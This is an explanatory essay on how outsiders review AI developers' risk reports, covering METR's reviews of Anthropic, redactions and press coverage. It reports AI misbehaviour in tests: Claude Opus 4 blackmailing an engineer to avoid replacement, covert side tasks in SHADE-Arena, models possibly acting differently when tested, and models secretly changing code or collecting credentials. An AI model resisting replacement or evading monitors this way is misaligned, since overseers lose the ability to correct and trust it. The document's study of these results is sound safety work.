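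Two of the significant issues would have remained even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for the automation of other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, but had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably true but wanted to see the reasons. It also objected that AI progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. If models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, research could still move dangerously fast. Sixteen confident answers that the model could not replace a researcher would not rule this out. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

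The other seven issues concern the survey or Anthropic's account of it. Like Mowshowitz, METR considered the cut-off a serious fault. It had seen the answer options and confirmed that the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who thought the idea ridiculous had no way to say so. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage. If all 16 respondents had chosen the first of these, their average estimate would have been below 1 per cent, much closer to the result Anthropic needed.

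METR also doubted that staff could judge such matters accurately, because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. Anthropic had acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote to the system card, where it wrote that heavy users might give a distorted picture because their work is unusually easy to automate, while people without much experience of the model can hardly have an informed opinion. METR graded the doubt about accuracy as a significant concern and the small number of respondents as a minor one.

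METR raised a new objection to the questionnaire itself, which it thought might nudge staff towards a reassuring answer through its title, its opening and above all the label on one table. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the company's name for its fourth level of safeguards, and had opened by telling staff that their answers would be a main input to the decision. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling people what a survey is for. It graded the problem as minor and recommended neutral wording.

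METR shared Mowshowitz's worry about the follow-ups but rated it as minor. People might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. But Anthropic had given METR some information about the five conversations, and METR found no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. METR's private access therefore partly helped Anthropic's case, although METR had seen only summaries that the company had written.

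The last two issues were errors in the published account. Anthropic's risk report said that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic later told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and that this person "was clearly answering something different" the first time, so the report had counted a missing answer as a no. METR graded this error as significant. It wrote that an accurate summary would say that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

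The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic also left that word out of the risk report. Someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think large ones would be, so the omission made the staff sound slightly more confident than they were.

### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report.

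Some of the difference came from material that Anthropic left out of the report, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and analysis of how staff used the model. METR found this material meaningful but insufficient, and it relied substantially on outside evidence, such as its own estimates of the length of software tasks the model could complete. It also noted that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have graded some of the issues as critical.

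METR's agreement in May is therefore weak support for the way Anthropic made its decision in February. When the model came out, nobody had months of public use as evidence. By the time METR published, the three months that the survey asked about had nearly or entirely passed, so METR was partly checking a forecast against the outcome. The forecast seems to have been right, but it could have been right even if it was made on poor grounds. Anthropic will also have to decide about its next model before anyone knows the outcome.

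### The two lists side by side

| Objection | Mowshowitz, February | METR, May | Did it need nonpublic material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50 per cent cut-off cannot rule the ability out | Raised | Significant | No, though the questionnaire confirmed that there was no lower option |
| The follow-ups may have pushed people towards no | Raised as a question | Minor | No, though private summaries made strong pressure look less likely |
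| Anthropic named no number of yeses that would count | Raised | Not raised | No |
| Staff may not have known about the experimental scaffold | Raised | Touched on in a recommendation to describe respondents' access | No |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Called the process "vibes" | Significant | No |
| Research could speed up dangerously without full automation | Not raised | Significant | No |
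| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated first | Not raised | Significant | No |
| Sixteen people is a small sample | Not raised | Minor | No |
| The survey's title and wording invited a no | Not raised | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Not raised | Significant | Yes |
| The risk report omitted the word "modest" | Not raised | Minor | Yes |

A careful outsider could have raised six of METR's nine issues in February, because they needed no private material, and Mowshowitz did raise the one most damaging to the survey. METR does not mention him, and its staff could easily have thought of such a simple point themselves. METR was more systematic, grading each issue and recommending a remedy for the cut-off. It is also a little unfair to fault Mowshowitz for missing a gap in an argument that Anthropic had not yet published, since he wasn't reviewing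 the risk report.

Three of the issues could not have been found without access, because they depended on the wording of the questionnaire or on what one respondent had said. Two of these, the missing answer and the missing word, were the only issues that METR dropped from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix them. They were also by far the easiest to fix, since Anthropic only had to edit a few words, so their removal may not show that developers respond better to reviewers with access. To address the objection about the cut-off or the third private finding, which concerned the survey's framing, Anthropic would have had to survey its staff again. METR left the finding about framing in both versions of its review.

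The correction about the missing answer is also less important than its grade suggests. At most it changes the result from 0 of 16 to 1 of 16, which still falls short of Anthropic's standard of "many affirmative responses". The cut-off, by contrast, affects how much all 16 answers are worth. The missing answer was also not entirely new to Anthropic, which had the record and told METR about it, though perhaps nobody at Anthropic had noticed that the published sentence was wrong.

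### One sentence in place of a page

The risk report says much less about the survey than the system card does. In a table of evidence, Anthropic describes the 16 respondents and the 50 per cent question, gives the result in the one sentence that METR found inaccurate, and adds a few remarks about the model's weaknesses. The report leaves out the split of 11, 3 and 2 and does not mention that anyone followed up. It does refer readers to the right section of the system card. It also states that some of the respondents' experience came from versions of the model before the final one, a useful fact that the card omits.

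If Anthropic had published only the risk report, readers could still have criticised the cut-off and the sample size, but they would not have known to ask what happened to the nearly one third of respondents who had first said yes. Mowshowitz's question about pressure depends entirely on the system card. METR also quoted the card when it discussed these five respondents, but it would have learned about them anyway from the private supplement. The extra page of detail was therefore much more valuable to the public than to METR.

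That page also contained a clue to the missing answer, because Anthropic had written that some of the five were "forecasting an easier or different threshold". Those respondents had not answered the intended question, and a reader could have asked whether each of the five later did. Mowshowitz quoted the passage in full but asked about pressure instead. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic stated that none of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding. Shortly afterwards, it wrote that some of them felt the model already could "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". Both statements can be true if "sufficiently powerful" means something more than three months away, but they are close enough to a contradiction to deserve a question.

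The change log on Anthropic's policy page runs to 26 May 2026 and lists no correction to the risk report. The log mostly records changes to the policy, so Anthropic may have corrected the report without listing it there. Even METR's suggested wording for the report would be incomplete, because it mentions a follow-up but not the five people who had first said yes.

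## What reviewers with private access add, and what they may publish

METR found three faults in Anthropic's account of its staff survey that nobody could have found in the public documents. In other reviews it has learned more important facts, also by asking for them. But a reviewer who has seen a company's confidential information can publish only what the company allows, so readers have to trust the reviewer about the rest.

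### How an access review works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows the procedure. Anthropic had argued in its pilot report that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. It sent METR the full report and the redacted version it planned to publish. It also sent a draft review by its internal critics, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell short of a danger threshold for autonomy.

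Near the start, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. The answers and documents led METR to ask how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how much more computation had gone into the new model, and what had become of a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others in calls with its staff. As the drafts changed, METR's list of issues shrank from 23 to 12.

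The public can read METR's review, Anthropic's report with the cuts marked, and the checklist questions. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers have to infer from the favourable verdict that the answers were good enough.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts, which was useful because only someone who has read a missing passage can tell whether it matters. METR looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had weighed the public's interest fairly, and whether anything missing affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought the cuts were justified. They were small and mostly covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data.

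Some of the missing material affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic had removed an estimate of the increase in computation behind Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked for a summary, and Anthropic responded by telling readers that it had shared this information with METR. METR's view that the reassuring verdict also applies to Opus 4.1 therefore rests partly on details the public cannot check.

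### What METR learned by asking

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found little of importance in them. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and it had minor objections to one or two labels. One passage that Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

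METR got further information from Anthropic's answers to over two dozen questions. The public report omits various facts from those answers without marking the omissions, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. The number of marked omissions can therefore greatly understate how much more the reviewers knew than readers did.

Some of the answers helped Anthropic. The company had scanned the tasks used to train Opus 4.6 for incentives to seek power, and METR at first graded the evidence from this scan as a significant problem. METR lowered the grade to minor after Anthropic described the results, some further scans and a human review. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but said a basic human check had found these no more worrying than the rest.

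Other answers weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic argued in its report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous aims because it was so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability. After hearing privately how the training had changed, and considering its own uncertain measurements, METR concluded that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. An outsider could have suspected this but could not have known how much the training had changed.

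Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had faults that nobody had caught. This was a sensible response, but people who had only the public report lacked the information to respond the same way.

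METR did not need private material to make its most important objections. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests and behave better in them than elsewhere, and it pointed to clear cases of cheating that remained. It also thought Anthropic had given very limited evidence of what the model could not do, relying mainly on the staff survey and making few predictions that a test could prove wrong. The outside research METR used came mainly from two public articles by people without private access, one on the forum LessWrong and one by Andon Labs, a company that tests how models run a simulated vending business.

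The 2025 review also contains objections that any careful reader could have made. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into breaking its rules as evidence that the model could not carry out complicated plans, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since staff would then trust it with less. METR replied that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

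METR's *Updates* also lists a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, dated 20 October 2026. The table compares the 2025 and March reviews with METR's 5 November review of the August report's section on automated research.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research |
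| What METR saw | The full report, a draft internal review, test data, and answers in writing and in calls | The full report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| What Anthropic withheld or could withhold | Small cuts to its own report; METR could not publish the checklist answers | Five passages of its own report, and facts given only in correspondence | Any nonpublic information in METR's review, though METR could disclose that there were cuts and whether they mattered |
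| Main disagreement | Opus 4 might reason "instinctively" towards bad aims without the tests revealing it | The model may recognise tests, and there is little evidence of the limits of its abilities | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |
| Verdict | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident without weeks of public use | Agreed that the risk was low |

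METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews. In March, it recorded its view only as "uncertain" on one of the supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's assessment.

### The assessment of November 2026

METR published its review of 5 November together with a larger study. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI in its own research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, each new model may arrive sooner than the last and leave less time for testing.

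METR's work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, as well as forecasts for a future model. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and used most of that to analyse the data.

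METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can mark automatically. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which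 would make the recent rise look bigger, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause. METR also found nothing, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that was about to stop the acceleration. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told it of early signs that this might change soon.

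Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and tell readers whether a finding depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some of the missing evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

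Anthropic's reason is fair. A company that has learned how to train models faster could speed up its rivals by publishing the details, which would increase the risk METR was studying. The cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and Chan and Huamani report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, because either would lead to the same cuts.

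The cuts matter more because the evidence is hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR's own staff disagreed among themselves. A second expert might have reached a different estimate from the same material, and readers have no way to find out whether one would.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who made the main objection to the staff survey in his commentary on Opus 4.6, reached a similar view of what readers were missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the index, which was only the part it could show. He particularly regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. He would have preferred fewer cuts but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment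 at all.

Mowshowitz's commentary also shows what access added. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the claim that its Mythos model was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. He had always doubted this claim but thought it was defensible for someone who plotted only the released models. Only Anthropic could supply the unreleased models' scores, and here it let METR publish them.

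### A factor of two

The review of 5 November contains the best example of reviewers learning something through private access that the published text concealed. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", which is the warning threshold in its policy.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

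Anthropic's sentence accurately summarized the company's best guess, because 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have led readers to think Anthropic was fairly sure it had not reached the threshold, when it was not sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

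Careful reading alone could not have uncovered this. A sceptic could have asked in August how close the estimate was to two, but only Anthropic could have answered. However, Anthropic had published a definite claim about the factor of two, and without it METR could not have shown that the public account was misleading.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that every leading AI company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed.

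Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive this access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company has given them computers and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, though it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

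In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delay is a drawback because an objection published after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

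The promise of no veto is valuable because a company with a veto could have suppressed METR's finding about the threshold. But redactions can still leave the public with a verdict and few of the reasons for it, as the November assessment shows. METR started that work two months before Anthropic described its newer terms, so "narrow" may be interpreted more strictly in later reports.

Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work with several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, states that nothing important to its conclusions was left out except where noted. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version omitted: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report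 to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. The later study probably lost more to redaction because it was about the speed of Anthropic's research, which is close to what a rival would most like to know.

### Can access replace publication?

Anthropic argues for embedded evaluators on the grounds that it cannot publish everything. It wrote that some of its safety information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about it. If they do this well, the public learns about risks that the company could not fully describe itself.

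Three weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should do more than deliver verdicts. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' claims about losing control of their models, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

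One of her arguments is that rival companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately. Their researchers therefore learn from one another mainly through published papers, system cards and risk reports, which often lack the detail to help much in practice. She also wants scientists outside the industry to take part, because an uncontrolled AI could harm them and they have much less to gain from rapid progress. She points out that nobody can judge an evaluator who publishes only a verdict. A company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods.

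Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR had recently investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not release its code or the instructions it gave to AI models. Cotra still believed that any careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. The November assessment falls well short of this standard because its readers lack most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

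Reviewers' private access can replace publication for some kinds of fact. Anyone who trusts METR to be honest can accept that Anthropic's scan failed on 4 per cent of its training tasks, and would gain little from seeing the log. But METR had to weigh ambiguous evidence to estimate the rate of progress at Anthropic. Even an honest reviewer can weigh such evidence badly, and critics can discover the mistake only if they can see the evidence too.

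The reviews of 2025 and March 2026 worked well in this respect because Anthropic had already published a long argument and METR tied most of its objections to particular claims in it. A reader can look up Anthropic's claim about jailbreaks, read METR's reply and decide who is right without trusting either.

### Independence and the choice of reviewer

Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the new arrangements, doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. It also rejects the comparison with banking because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

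METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking.

METR has a better defence against the charge that money influences its reviews. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators bar them from owning its shares or depending on it financially. But METR needs access to do this kind of work, and Anthropic decides who gets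 it. A reviewer in that position might soften a criticism to keep its access, even without being paid and perhaps without noticing.

The reports of 5 November are some evidence against this worry. METR reported publicly that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration and had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, shortly before the company planned to sell its shares. A reviewer anxious to please would have avoided that subject. The result also seems to have surprised METR, whose team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Gyges wrote in September, before these reports. The point about authority still stands, because METR could publish its finding but could not make Anthropic act on it.

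Confidentiality makes it harder to judge a reviewer's independence. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in every review in the table, and again in May 2026. The risk may have been low each time, or a less friendly reviewer might have disagreed. Outsiders can try to settle this by checking METR's reasoning, but they cannot check the parts that rest on evidence it is not allowed to disclose. Companies do have reason to be careful about what they share with reviewers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

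Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Unlike METR, an auditor hired by a company has a financial reason to keep its client happy, so the case for making it publish its evidence is stronger. Another option is to let someone other than the company decide who sees the full record. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read what the company removed from METR's assessment.

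## Who responds to a release, and what the responses contain

METR can question Anthropic's staff and read internal documents, but nearly everyone else who responds to a release has only what the company published. These respondents include journalists, specialist commentators, academics, campaigners, lawmakers, organisations that grade developers, and employees of rival companies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report drew responses from several of these groups within days.

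### News coverage of the August report

Most of the early stories led with the higher misalignment rating. Those reports were accurate but told readers little because, as Mowshowitz noted, nobody seems to have strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty", so the higher rating doesn't mean that it had measured a greater danger.

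Some coverage was wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said the new rating applied to "Threat Model 2", which it described as a category of hazards smaller than the catastrophes in "Threat Model 1". Anthropic's first threat model is misalignment and its second is automated research, and the company included both because either could end in catastrophe. Readers of the story would have thought only a minor risk had risen.

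The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. According to its *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), Anthropic was withholding its internal Model 2 over misalignment and cybersecurity concerns. But Anthropic had told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Danger may still have been one reason for withholding the model, and Mowshowitz lists it among several plausible ones. The monitor wrongly presented a guess about Anthropic's motive as something the company had disclosed.

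The Next Web read more carefully, noticing both the missing biological filters and a change in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Together, these statements imply that the models might have crossed the old threshold. Mowshowitz also noticed the narrowing, and thought substitution was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others.

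### Two specialist readings

A day after the release, a security specialist published a blog post about it on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The specialist calls the risk labels the least interesting part of the report and concentrates on the incidents and the monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitors check between 0.02 and 100 per cent of internal traffic, depending on its type. The specialist objects that the cybersecurity incidents behind the new rating all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at only 0.2 per cent.

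This is a specific objection, but it needs two corrections. According to the same post, the new rating resulted mainly from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran those tests itself, so Anthropic's sampling of its own internal traffic probably didn't affect them. A low sampling rate also matters less for a long attack. If Anthropic samples each request independently, the chance of sampling at least one request out of 500 is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, though the monitor would still have to recognise that request as suspicious.

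Mowshowitz went through the misalignment argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts: natural misalignment that does harm through one of eight listed pathways, natural misalignment that does harm in other ways, and misalignment that somebody engineers. It rates the engineered part "low", but also writes that its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low". Mowshowitz replied that the total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the rating had to be at least "low" whatever happened in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could answer that "very low" described only the eight pathways, but it would have to say so, because the published wording suggests that the higher rating was a precaution.

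Mowshowitz also criticized the list of pathways. Anthropic argues that each of the eight is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time, and treats this as good evidence about the overall risk. Mowshowitz compared this to testing a student on questions the student has already seen, because the threats a developer has prepared for are a biased sample of what might go wrong. His objection weakens the step from "we have dealt with these" to "the risk is low", though it doesn't show that a ninth threat exists.

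Anthropic's numbers for novel biological weapons gave him something more precise to criticise. As Mowshowitz reports them, the company put the chance that any one well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade as the high end of estimates for the whole risk, and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz asked how many groups it had in mind. The figures suggest an answer. For one group, they multiply to:

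- Low end: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000
- High end: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

With ten groups, these become roughly 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the published range. He thought the last probability was far too low, given the history of accidental releases. If it were 50 per cent, the high end would rise to about 1 in 20. Readers can calculate the effect of this disagreement only because Anthropic published the separate probabilities.

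Mowshowitz ended up more worried about misalignment than Anthropic was, and was inclined to call the risk "medium". He had assumed Anthropic's arguments were the best it could find and had expected them to be stronger, so reading them lowered his confidence. But he also wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of risk reports, because Anthropic had revealed embarrassing failures it did not have to disclose.

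Even Mowshowitz probably misread one passage. Anthropic wrote that Model 2 was a smaller advance than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thought the comparison itself implied that Model 2 was several releases ahead. A commenter replied that Anthropic had said the opposite, and that Anthropic's capability index put the model only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. Some evidence did support Mowshowitz, since Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent of a set of difficult past problems at Anthropic, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The disagreement shows that detailed publication also helps by letting readers correct each other.

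Lawmakers can ask for facts that are missing from a document. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked which models and dates the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could confirm that the three known hacking incidents were the only ones. The office also asked how a model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come. These questions are specific, but only Anthropic can answer them, and the office complained that the company had not fully answered earlier ones. The letter concerns Anthropic's security incidents, not its risk report.

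### The blackmail test

The most famous result in any system card is probably from the one Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company, where emails showed that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

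The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the model turned to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline". Both articles explained that the company was fictional, but someone who saw only the TechCrunch headline could easily have thought the model had threatened real engineers. Anthropic had also disclosed that it built the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

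Nine months later, SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) repeated the result in a story about the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. The headline had a similar fault, because it left out Anthropic's qualification that the model supported such efforts "in small ways". NDTV's coverage was fairer. It described the model sending unauthorised emails and collecting login credentials, but also quoted Anthropic's reassuring conclusion about the overall risk.

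Many people complained that the blackmail scenario was contrived, which Anthropic had already acknowledged. More informed critics asked what a contrived scenario can show. In the essay *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that such tests are crude fiction, and that a language model given a story about a threatened AI may simply play the part. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. The paper called for clearer hypotheses and proper control conditions. In the blackmail test, a control might keep the affair in the emails but remove the threat of replacement, to see whether the model was trying to protect itself.

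A larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, partly answered these critics in June 2025. The study, whose authors included Anthropic staff, tested 16 models and published its code. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others also resorted to blackmail. Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the view that the model was knowingly acting out a story, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

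In a follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described four more failures, in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached whistleblowers. These cases show that the problem is not confined to one scenario, but they are also simulations, so the argument about realism continues. The public learned mostly about the 84 per cent, and a developer that saw the coverage might well publish less next time. But the card also led to a useful argument about method that continued for more than a year.

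### When the document is missing

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both work for competitors, but anyone could verify that the document was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI had not published the results, so outsiders had no way to judge whether the tests were any good.

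The criticism changed when xAI published a model card and a risk framework that August. In the framework, the company committed to keeping Grok's rate of dishonesty below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a post titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that such a test provides little evidence about whether a model might cause a catastrophe, and that the 50 per cent threshold is very lenient. His post is at least as hostile as the July remarks, but it identifies a threshold that xAI could change.

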